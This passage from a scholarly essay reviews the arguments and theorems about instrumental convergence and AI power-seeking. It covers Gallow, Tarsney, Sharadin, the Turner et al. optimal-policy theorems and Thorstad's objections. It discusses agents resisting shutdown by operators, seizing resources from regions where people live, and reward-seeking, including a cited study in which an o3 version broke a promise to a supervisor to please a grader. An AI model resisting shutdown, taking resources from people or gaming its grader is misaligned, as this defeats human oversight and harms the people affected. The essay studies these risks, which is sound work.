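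Gallow replied that he had wanted to prove things about every possible decision, not to model any particular one. He said that in a decision like the one the reader described, two of the biases he had identified work against each other. More plans begin by seeking power, which makes the agent more likely to choose one of them, but those plans also leave more to chance, which makes the agent less likely to choose them. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

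The reader then proposed a version in which neither bias applies, because nothing is left to chance and better technology doesn't increase the number of later choices. We can adapt the robot example to this version by having the engine allow only three moves a day. The robot can go five kilometres left, go five kilometres right, or stay where it is. Each of the four options on the first day now leads to nine complete histories. If the robot can care about any detail of a history, and all 36 histories are equally likely to be its favourite, it fits the engine exactly a quarter of the time. By Gallow's test, fitting the engine isn't convergent, even though the engine lets the robot travel much further.

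This result depends on the third of Gallow's conditions, which other readers of the draft criticized. It implies that an agent's loving one history is no evidence that it will like an almost identical one. Real goals are rarely like that. Someone who wants milk delivered doesn't usually care which of two equally quick routes the robot takes. If similar outcomes have similar values, the places an agent can reach by moving a little way are all about equally good, so being able to move further lets it look for somewhere much better.

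Gallow replied to complaints of this kind that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and that anyone who rejects it should say which distribution the thesis assumes. This is fair, because Bostrom never specified one. But Gallow's negative findings are much less informative about goals that ignore most details of history, and the goals developers would want an AI to have are probably of this kind.

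### Tarsney's definitions of power

Tarsney builds the advantage of a better position into his model. He represents a series of choices as a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Each path through the tree ends in one of a fixed set of final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice it might face, so it determines a lottery, which is a probability for each final outcome. He describes the agent's position at any point by the set of lotteries it could still bring about. Roughly, the wider this set, the more power the agent has.

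Tarsney also supposes that the agent's goals are random, but he assumes less about them than Gallow does. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment of utilities more or less probable, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent of each other. A "random agent" has goals of this kind, maximises expected utility and picks at random when two options tie.

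Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, one ranked above the other. Tarsney calls the ranking *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. The ranking is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher position, and *absolutely* convergent if it always does so with probability 1. He then offers four ways to define when one position gives more power than another.

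| Definition | The first position gives more power if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery that the second offers, and others besides | strict |
| Interiority | all the second position's lotteries lie strictly inside the first position's set, with room to improve in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | weak only |
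| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | strict |

The first definition fits a simple case. One café offers only tea, and another offers tea or coffee. An agent that prefers coffee goes to the second café. An agent that prefers tea can get it at either, so it tosses a coin. If both preferences are equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the agent chooses the second café. Tarsney's proof for the general case (Proposition 1) works the same way. Adding lotteries to a set never makes the best available lottery worse, and for some goals it makes it better.

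Interiority guarantees an improvement for every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. Suppose there are three outcomes. In one position, an agent can give any outcome a probability of 50%, with 25% for each of the others. In a second position, it can give any outcome 90%, with 5% for each of the others. Every agent with a preference among the outcomes does better in the second position. Money or energy might improve an agent's position in this way, by making it more effective at whatever it decides to do. To prove the general result (Proposition 2), Tarsney takes the best lottery in the smaller set and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The new lottery is better and still lies within the larger set.

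These two definitions apply only when one position offers everything that the other does. Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so Tarsney also considers definitions under which it doesn't matter *which* outcomes an agent can control. Under these definitions, a café that serves coffee or juice gives more power than one that serves only tea, because if we relabel tea as coffee, the first café offers everything the second does and more.

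For permuted inclusion, though, he can prove only weak convergence (Proposition 3). In his counterexample to anything stronger, one option leads to a single lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other leads to a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, the second option offers the same lottery as the first option and one more, so it gives more power. But the third outcome has the same probability in every lottery, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers the first outcome or the second, and the chance that it chooses the more powerful position is 50%.

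Permuted interiority avoids this problem (Proposition 4), although it doesn't make the choice certain. One position might give an agent great control over outcomes it barely cares about, while the other gives it limited control over the outcomes it cares about most.

Gallow's remark about birthday candles might seem to apply here, since it can look obvious that an agent would want more lotteries to choose from. Tarsney replies that his results also tell us something about risk. Suppose an agent can settle for a weaker position, or gamble on a stronger one with a probability p of ending up with some bad outcome instead. It should gamble if

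p < (value of stronger position − value of weaker position) / (value of stronger position − value of bad outcome)

If the stronger position is worth 0.8, the weaker one 0.5 and the bad outcome 0, the agent will accept any risk of the bad outcome below 37.5% to reach the stronger position. When the stronger position has more power in the sense of interiority, it is always worth more than the weaker one, so every agent with preferences will accept some risk to reach it. This brings Tarsney closer to the pursuit claim than the observation that power is useful. But the risk may have to be very small. If the stronger position were worth only 0.51, the limit would be about 2%.

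### Why survival reappears

Tarsney thinks his first two results partly vindicate survival as a convergent goal. An agent that has been destroyed can do nothing, so only one lottery over the future remains open to it. An agent that survives could presumably bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, but it could also do other things. Survival therefore offers everything that destruction does and more, so a random agent is more likely to choose it.

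Gallow says that the bias he describes, towards options that leave more choices for later, may favour survival in particular decisions. Suppose a robot can shut down now or stay on and pick one of three projects. There are four possible histories, and the robot stays on in three of them. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it stays on 75% of the time.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree about whether the result generalises. Tarsney's proof requires that an agent that survives and does nothing can bring about the same outcome as one that no longer exists. In Gallow's grand worlds it never can, because an idle agent and a destroyed agent count as different outcomes, and the agent might care about the difference. An agent that wants to be switched off, for example, can't get what it wants by doing nothing. Survival therefore doesn't include everything that destruction offers, and Tarsney's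 proof doesn't apply. The bias then depends on the particular decision, and in the roulette game it favours risking death. Tarsney's proof doesn't cover the roulette game either, because playing a round and taking the safe option lead to different sets of lotteries, and neither set contains the other.

For most goals that people would give a machine, being idle is no different from being destroyed, so Tarsney's idealisation seems reasonable. But he also assumes that the robot can survive without giving anything up. If it had to fight its operators to stay on, it would lose whatever it used up in the fight, and the lotteries available to it would no longer include the one it gets by shutting down quietly.

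Tarsney treats information in a similar way. An agent can always ignore free information and act as it would have without it, so the information never removes a lottery from its set. This too is an idealisation, and one of Gallow's examples shows how it can fail. An agent wants only paperclips. Someone who predicts its behaviour perfectly has already given it 100 paperclips if, and only if, they predicted that it would later hand over one. Before deciding whether to hand one over, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

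Suppose the agent always chooses the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it knows the prediction, it has nothing to gain by handing over a paperclip, so it won't, and it can expect to have received none. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will hand one over, because doing so is a sign it received the 100. A sophisticated agent of this kind therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, and expects to end up with nine instead of none. A resolute agent would refuse to give up the 90, hand over the one paperclip whatever it learned, and expect to end up with 99. Such cases are unusual, but machines whose code other people can read may face them more often than humans do.

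Tarsney's agents assign utility only to final outcomes, so they can't object to seeking power in itself. He acknowledges that real agents might. If so, no goal would be absolutely convergent, because an agent could always dislike the required action enough not to pursue the goal. He suspects that the weaker kinds of convergence would still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. But he leaves a full investigation to further work.

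### Why no ranking covers every choice

All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no measure can give every position a score such that a random agent would always be more likely to choose the higher-scoring of two positions.

Suppose an agent has two options, each of which leads to one of three outcomes. Under option A, the agent rules out one outcome of its choice, and the other two each have a probability of 1/2. Under option B, the agent chooses one outcome to have a probability of 3/5, and the other two each have a probability of 1/5.

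The first example is an agent that is easy to please. It gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other two a utility of 1. With option A, it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1. With option B, the best it can do is favour one of the good outcomes, for an expected utility of 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it chooses A.

Consider an agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other two. Option A lets it rule out one of the bad outcomes, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2. Option B lets it make the outcome it wants more likely, which gives it an expected utility of 3/5, so it chooses B.

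So if most agents are easy to please, a random agent will probably choose A, and if most are hard to please, it will probably choose B. Tarsney's assumptions about random goals allow either case. He requires every region of goals to have some probability, but a distribution can meet this condition and still put almost all of its probability close to one of these two types. Ranking either option above the other therefore gives the wrong prediction in one of the two cases.

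Suppose the agent's best outcome has a utility of 1, its worst 0 and its middle one m. Option A is then worth (1 + m)/2 and option B is worth 3/5 + m/5, so the agent prefers A whenever m is greater than 1/3. If all three utilities were drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the agent would choose A two-thirds of the time. But that figure depends on the distribution, and the idea of power gives us no reason to use that one.

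Tarsney describes one measure that gives every position a score. The score is the highest probability that the agent could give a set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. Here option A scores about 0.69 and option B scores 0.65. The measure correctly ranks the options for the agent that is easy to please, but the agent that is hard to please would still choose B.

The first agent wants the kind of power that would protect it from a disaster, and the second wants the kind that would bring about one rare thing. To predict which kind an AI would seek, we would need to know something about its goals, or at least about the process that produced them. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence lets us predict what agents with unknown goals will do only in some situations, though he thinks it is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

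### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Almost everyone agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever would promote one of its goals. Sharadin asks what it means to "promote" a goal.

Sharadin's view is that we should always name the alternative when we say that an action promotes a goal. Suppose an academic has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, a 75% chance if he publishes sporadically and almost no chance if he never publishes. Sporadic publishing promotes tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. If we instead compared each option with his overall chance of tenure, which is already about 91% because he will probably publish regularly, sporadic publishing would count against his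 goal, although it is far better than not publishing at all.

An agent may have a reason to do something alarming only in comparison with a particular alternative. Sharadin points out that almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison. This should worry Brett's neighbours only if those are likely to be his only two options. Similarly, almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources rather than none, but an agent that can easily get a moderate amount will rarely face that choice. Sharadin suggests that we could make a moderate amount easy to get by guaranteeing every agent, including artificial ones, a basic income.

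The worrying claim is that almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts of resources. Sharadin thinks this is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

He also considers a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. Someone who wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach gets closer to that goal with every grain counted, but gets no closer by acquiring a fortune. This account can't settle much by itself, because buying a plane ticket is an obvious way to reach a destination even though it doesn't make the world any more like one in which you have arrived. Sharadin notes that the account's defenders usually combine it with one based on probability.

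The gum example works against the claim that *almost all* goals call for extreme resources. It has less force against Bostrom's definition, which requires only a wide range of goals, because there are many goals for which more resources are better. Sharadin calls these goals "open-ended" and gives calculating the digits of pi as an example. He replies first that nobody has shown that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are open-ended. Second, he argues that even an agent with an open-ended goal may do better to pursue moderate resources, because acquiring extreme amounts is harder and can fail in ways that leave the agent much worse off than if it had tried for less.

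This is Gallow's point about the billionaire again, and it is weakest against the kind of agent Bostrom had in mind, which has no rivals and can expand with little effort.

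## What the theorems about optimal policies prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) worked out mathematically how often seeking power is optimal in a given environment, as Turner had asked for in the 2019 debate. They proved that in many environments where an agent can shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid doing so. Gallow's and Tarsney's results depend on how one picks goals at random. Turner and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence by rearranging the rewards of whatever goal one starts with.

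### The environment and the goal

The paper starts with a Markov decision process without rewards, which consists of a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action. The goal is specified separately by a reward function R, which assigns a number R(s) to every state s. At each step the agent collects the reward of the state it is in. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward, written V*_R(s) when the agent starts in state s.

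Suppose a robot has finished a job. It can shut down, or it can go into a corridor with doors to a kitchen, a library and a garage. It can't restart after shutting down, and it can't leave any of the three rooms after entering, so there are four final states. If we multiply both totals by the same constant, shutting down is worth R(off) and going on is worth

(1 − γ) × R(corridor) + γ × (highest reward among the three rooms)

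If γ is 0.999, the corridor's reward has a weight of only a thousandth, so we can ignore it. The robot then continues whenever at least one of the rooms has a higher reward than being off.

### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

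V*_R(s) is how well the agent could do from state s if R were its goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward for being in s, whatever it does next. The remaining future rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the reward per step. The formula then averages over a probability distribution of reward functions, because power should help with many goals.

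If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the robot's power when it is off is 1/2, the average of one such number. Its power in the corridor is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers, because it can pick the best of three rooms. One action "seeks more power" than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power, so going on seeks more power than shutting down. Power in this sense doesn't depend on other agents, and a robot alone in the universe could have a great deal of it.

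### The permutation argument

These numbers depend on the distribution. If we were certain that the robot's reward function gave 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the formula would give it a power of 1 when it was off and 0 in the corridor. So Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and ask what happens when its rewards are swapped between states, rather than relying on a single distribution.

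Suppose the four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, and in those the robot shuts down. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the highest reward, and the robot goes on.

We can also prove that going on wins without listing the cases. Take any order in which the robot prefers to be off, and swap the reward for being off with the reward for the kitchen. The robot now prefers the kitchen. Two different orders are still different after the swap, so at least as many orders favour going on as favour shutting down. Swapping with the library or the garage gives two more sets of six, and no order turns up twice, because the best room is different in each set. (The paper's permutations also move the rewards of the corridor and the starting point, but if all the rewards are different, three-quarters of the orders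 still favour going on.)

The paper calls the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy its reverse, not counting ties. The same definition applies to probability distributions over reward functions, so the paper can make claims about power without choosing a particular distribution.

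This is a weak sense of "most", because one swap guarantees only that going on at least ties the vote. The three-to-one majority in the example comes from having three rooms to swap with. Turner and colleagues ask whether a million different swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one, but leave the question for future work.

The definition also counts every member of an orbit equally. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that people may in practice be more likely to specify some members than others, and it adds later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. It responds that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking. That may be true, but the paper doesn't prove it.

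### The two main results

The first main result is that states with more options have more power. An option here is a way for the agent to divide its time, after discounting, among states. Each policy determines one such division.

In the paper's example, an agent can enter a left room or a right room, each with two spots beyond the entrance. In the right room the agent can stay at either spot or go back and forth between them. In the left room it can stay at only one spot and has to leave the other each time it visits. If we match each spot on the left with one on the right, the agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, and can also stay at the second spot. So for most distributions, a spot on the right gives at least as much power as the matching spot on the left, at any discount rate. With independent rewards between 0 and 1 and negligible discounting, power is 2/3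 on the right and 7/12 on the left.

The second main result is that preserving options tends to be optimal. Suppose the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, and the agent can reach each set of options only by taking the corresponding action now. Then for most reward functions, the action that leaves more options is at least as good. Most reward functions therefore favour the right room over the left, however much the agent discounts the future. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies will likewise tend not to break a vase immediately, because that would rule out everything the agent could have done with an intact one.

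Both results need an exact match between the two sets of options, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to satisfy. Even the robot's choice doesn't satisfy it, because the robot has to spend a step in the corridor before it can settle in a room. A robot that cared only about the next step would compare the corridor with being off, and would choose the corridor for only half of the possible orders. To cover shutdown more generally, Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so that a step in a corridor doesn't count. They prove that for most reward functions such an agent won't end up in a given final state if it could end up in others. An agent can't leave a shutdown state, so to avoid ending up there it must never enter it.

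Pac-Man illustrates the theorem if we keep the usual rules of movement but allow any reward function instead of the usual score. Going left runs the player into a ghost and ends the game, while going right leaves thousands of other possible endings, so most reward functions favour going right. But in this version the "game over" state shows the final position of the pieces, and different positions count as different states, so many of the endings still available after going right are also deaths. The theorem implies that the player will tend to avoid dying immediately. To conclude that it will tend to avoid dying at all, we would have to treat every death as the same state, or show that the endings in which it survives outnumber those in which it dies.

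An action can also be power-seeking without being optimal. Suppose a driver can enter a one-way street at the first of three parking spaces or at the second. Entering at the first gives the driver more power, because all three spaces are still reachable. But if each space is equally likely to be the best, the first is best only one time in three. Otherwise, entering there is a detour. Turner and colleagues prove in an appendix that such cases exist, which is why they need separate theorems about power and optimality.

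### What remains a conjecture

The theorems are about optimal policies across reward functions. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the results, calls the finding "a regularity in optimal action across different goals" and adds that readers can't use it to decide when to seek power for their own goals. The theorems assume an environment with finitely many states and an agent that observes it completely and acts perfectly. They don't cover how a system comes to have a goal.

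Turner and colleagues go further when they discuss their results. They think agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But they say they don't yet understand formally when or why power-seeking would disempower others, and that the results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

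The theorems would support the conjecture in an environment where taking other people's resources leads to a larger set of final states than leaving them alone. That seems likely if nobody can resist. If people can fight back, trade or refuse to cooperate, leaving their resources alone might lead to the larger set, and finding out would require modeling those responses.

### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

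Thorstad objects that these theorems don't support the premise that the argument for a takeover needs. That premise, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which matters later in the argument, when someone says that we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over. But they give us no reason to think that the AI would try to take over.

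A defender might reply that the best way to keep options open is to take as many resources as possible, partly so that people can't use them to close those options off. Thorstad answers that an agent, like a person, may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. He also points out that "power" in the theorems means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent might seek it to save the whales. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he also says that an agent could even seek power by shutting itself down, if it valued shutdown most.

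He is right about what the theorems say, but avoiding shutdown can bring an agent into conflict with people. Suppose the robot's operators have decided to switch it off. It can comply, or it can resist, with a probability q of getting away and reaching the room of its choice. If it fails, the operators switch it off anyway. With negligible discounting, resisting is worth

q × (highest reward among the three rooms) + (1 − q) × R(off)

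This is more than R(off) whenever one of the rooms is better than being off, so the same 18 orders out of 24 favour resisting, however small q is. A failed attempt leaves the robot off, as it would be if it hadn't resisted. If failing led to something worse for the robot than being off, such as operators giving it goals it doesn't want, it would resist only if q was high enough.

The theorems support the worry that machines might resist being switched off, at least when resisting carries no penalty. They don't establish how far the resistance would go. An agent might only need to escape one group of operators to reach the final state it most prefers, and that is a much smaller step than taking control from humanity.

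### Dreamland

Thorstad's other main objection is to the counting. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland or affect anything outside it.

Suppose the robot's Dreamland has nine states. Together with the three rooms, that makes twelve states where the robot could stay for good. If all twelve rewards are different and every ordering of them counts equally, the best state is in Dreamland in three quarters of the orderings. By the same reasoning that led us to expect the robot to avoid shutdown, we should now expect it to enter Dreamland and stay there.

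Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then giving every agent a Dreamland would be a simple remedy for the danger they describe. If they say instead that a sophisticated agent would notice that the nine states are nearly the same and value them about equally, they give up counting states, and with it their reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

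We can see how much depends on the count by supposing that the robot distinguishes k kinds of outcome outside and m kinds in the place where it retires. If every order of their rewards is equally likely, the chance that it goes on is

k/(k + m)

With three rooms and one shutdown state, the chance is 3/4. With nine states in Dreamland, it falls to 1/4, but if the robot regards all nine as equivalent, it is 3/4 again. The rooms might also be equivalent to the robot. If it cares only about staying dry and every room is equally dry, then k = 1, and if being off also counts as a single kind of outcome, the chance is 1/2.

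The theorem's result depends on what the agent can choose between, not just on how someone chose to describe the environment. We could describe the switched-off robot in more detail, by its position on the floor or the charge left in its battery, but this wouldn't give the robot more options. If it shuts down now, it ends up in one of those more detailed states and can't move to another. Dreamland changes the answer because it gives the robot nine more options.

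So a defender can accept that an agent with random rewards would enter a big enough Dreamland. But Dreamland would have to offer more options than the outside world, which would be difficult. The remedy also wouldn't work well for agents that anyone wants to build. Someone who buys a robot to fetch coffee wants its rewards to depend on coffee. All the states in Dreamland are equally useless to such a robot, so it has a reason to stay out for as long as somebody wants coffee. Its designers could make Dreamland more rewarding, but if they made it better than fetching coffee, the robot would enter Dreamland and stop working.

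I find no way to make this reply without saying something about the robot's goals, and that is the important concession.

The robot stays out of Dreamland because the coffee is outside. This is Russell's original argument, and the permutations add little to it. Thorstad makes the related objection that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

### Taking resources from places an agent doesn't care about

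An earlier set of theorems covers taking resources, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture about. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it always follows the best available strategy.

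The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a way of acting in a region that gives back all the resources it uses and yields some extra. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy at first but later pays it back. Thorstad sets out three results:

1. If an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there, as long as this doesn't use resources it needs elsewhere.
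2. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.
3. If the agent does care about the region, but the region's state can make a difference of at most c to its utility, it still takes the resources when the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

Their illustration is a universe made of bits. In Thorstad's description, an agent gains a unit of energy by permanently scrambling a 1, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent's home region contains ten 0s, and it values each 1 there at one unit of utility. People live in another region, which contains four 1s. If the agent doesn't care about the people's region, it scrambles all four 1s there and turns four 0s at home into 1s, for a gain of 4. If it values each 1 in the people's region at w, it loses 4w by scrambling them, so it scrambles them only when w is less than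 1.

Unlike the permutation argument, these theorems don't need random goals. They start with an agent that cares little or nothing about a region and derive what it will do there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use them to answer people who expect a powerful AI to trade with us or leave us alone. In their model, an agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from taking what it wants by force. A region the agent cares about isn't necessarily safe either, because the agent may rearrange it in a way the people there would hate.

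The theorems don't apply if people defend their region so well that the agent would use up more resources than it took. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will do, that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and that extra resources never do any harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that independent regions are not entirely realistic and that a better model would include the agent in its environment. They also say that the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

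Thorstad agrees that the results are unsurprising. He says he grinds up coffee beans every morning and doesn't care about their welfare, but he asks why a superintelligence would care so little about people. The model takes its weights as given, and designers could presumably give the people's region a high one. In the example above, any w greater than 1 protects the four bits. This is a fair criticism of the theorems as an argument for the takeover claim, but it assumes that designers can choose what a system values, which is one of the main points in dispute.

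### Turner's later verdict

All of these theorems describe agents that find the best possible strategy. As Turner and colleagues noticed, this means you have the power to win the lottery by their definition, because some policy leads you to pick the winning ticket, even though you don't know which ticket that is.

Turner and colleagues give a more elaborate example in an appendix. An agent chooses between two forks and has an astronomical number of actions at each. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An optimal agent has more options on the right, where it can reach three final states instead of two. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two special actions. In practice it can reach only one final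 state on the right, so the left gives it more power. They suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent knows about, but their main theorems don't use that measure.

A critic pressed this point in an online exchange with Turner, arguing that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complicated and would take infinite computing power to find. He compared it to a cheat sheet that lists the right move for every situation, which is different from skill. Turner answered that it made sense to solve the simple case first, as physicists do when they ignore friction, and that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. He conceded in a footnote that the proofs he had in mind cover simple algorithms that nobody uses for serious work. The critic replied that, in that case, almost no agent worth discussing has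 been proven to reach the optimal policy.

Turner later wrote that the critic had been right and that he had been very wrong to disagree. He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less useful. By then he and Tadepalli had tried to extend the results beyond optimal policies in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. He still thought the theorems were informative about a system that has its own goals and plans how to achieve them, but he no longer thought they should be read as claims about the optimal policy for the reward function used to train it.

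## From possible goals to the goals of a trained agent

If the theorems are about the goals a system actually has, as Turner came to think, the takeover claim depends on which goals training produces. People often add that the training objective can be arbitrary.

### Three meanings of "an arbitrary objective"

The sentence "an AI with an arbitrary objective will seek power" can mean at least three things:

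- *A random goal:* if we draw the agent's goal from some distribution over possible goals, the agent will probably seek power.
- *A chosen objective:* whatever developers decide to train the agent for, it will seek power.
- *Any goal whatever:* there is no possible goal that would lead an agent not to seek power.

The claim about any goal whatever is false, as we have seen, and Bostrom's thesis doesn't need it.

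Gallow's and Tarsney's results are about random goals. Anyone who uses the permutation argument to predict what a particular agent will do also has to assume that the agent's goal is a fair random sample of the rearrangements.

The takeover claim is about objectives that people chose for an agent, such as writing working code or answering questions helpfully. It could be true because achieving the chosen objective requires power, as fetching coffee does in Russell's model. It could also be true because the agent ends up with a goal that nobody chose, in which case results about random goals could become relevant again.

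Tarsney warns that results give only limited support to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis if they depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals, because the thesis is supposed to hold for agents in general. Predictions about trained agents require such assumptions, and the ones that matter are about training.

### Why reward need not become the goal

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning would probably not produce a "reward optimizer". He defines this as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Reward strengthens certain kinds of action, but nothing in that process requires the agent to care about the reward itself. Textbooks describe the agent's job as maximising reward, so it is natural to expect training to produce an agent that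 wants it.

In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot gets better at spotting rubbish and picking it up. Later it learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, training would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and it would spend less time collecting rubbish. A robot that wants to put rubbish in the bin therefore has a reason not to press the button. This is Bostrom's argument for goal preservation, but here preserving the goal makes the robot safer.

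It doesn't make the robot entirely safe. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, said the robot would probably still want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values.

Turner also considers the argument that training selects agents with high reward and so must eventually select agents that want reward. He replies that training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always comes with reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then training favours agents that like red things as much as agents that like reward. This is a good reply to the claim that selection alone determines the agent's goal, but it doesn't show that reward is an unlikely goal, since wanting reward is one of the motives that training favours.

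Proofs that some algorithms eventually reach the optimal policy don't change Turner's mind, because they assume that the agent explores very widely. A real-world agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner said he hadn't analysed what happens when developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model that has already learned from human text, and this gap in the essay matters more now than it did in 2022. A robot trained from scratch can't think about reward early in training because it doesn't have the concept, but a language model has learned a lot about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about them from the start. Turner has since given up part of his argument for this reason, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce agents that care mainly about the reward signal.

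Testing this is difficult because a model that seeks a grader's approval and a model that aims to complete its task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. They train the model on documents that describe what the grader rewards, then check whether its behaviour changes to match. In one environment, the model has to break a promise to a supervisor to complete its task. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The model's written reasoning often made the choice explicit.

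They also studied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. Its behaviour shifted towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred by an average of 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. They conclude that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training proceeds.

These results count against a strong reading of Turner's title. The o3 version usually gave up its task when it believed the grader preferred honesty, which nearly fits his definition of a reward optimizer. But a model might follow a grader's preferences to serve some other goal, and choosing the answer a grader likes is very different from seizing control of the grader.

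### Keys, coins and proxies

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a trained agent behaves well in training but pursues a different goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In these cases, the reward function is correct and the agent stays competent in the new situations.

In a keys-and-chests game, an agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses each key to open one chest. It gets a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes contain twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabs every key it sees does very well. In the test mazes, which contain twice as many keys as chests, the agent goes out of its way to collect all the keys before it opens the last chest, although half of them are useless. Sometimes it even spends the rest of the game trying to collect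 the pictures of keys in its own inventory, which is displayed in the corner of the screen.

Keys are an instrumental goal for an agent that wants to open chests, so a good planner would stop collecting them once it had enough. This agent behaves as though keys were a final goal. That suggests a route to power-seeking that Omohundro didn't describe. If money or computing power helped with nearly every task in training, an agent might learn to pursue them for their own sake, and continue after they had stopped being useful. Instrumental convergence would then explain why training favoured the habit, but the agent wouldn't need to reason about means and ends. The experiment shows only that this can happen to a small network in a simple game, with keys in place of power.

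In CoinRun, another of their games, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. But they greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

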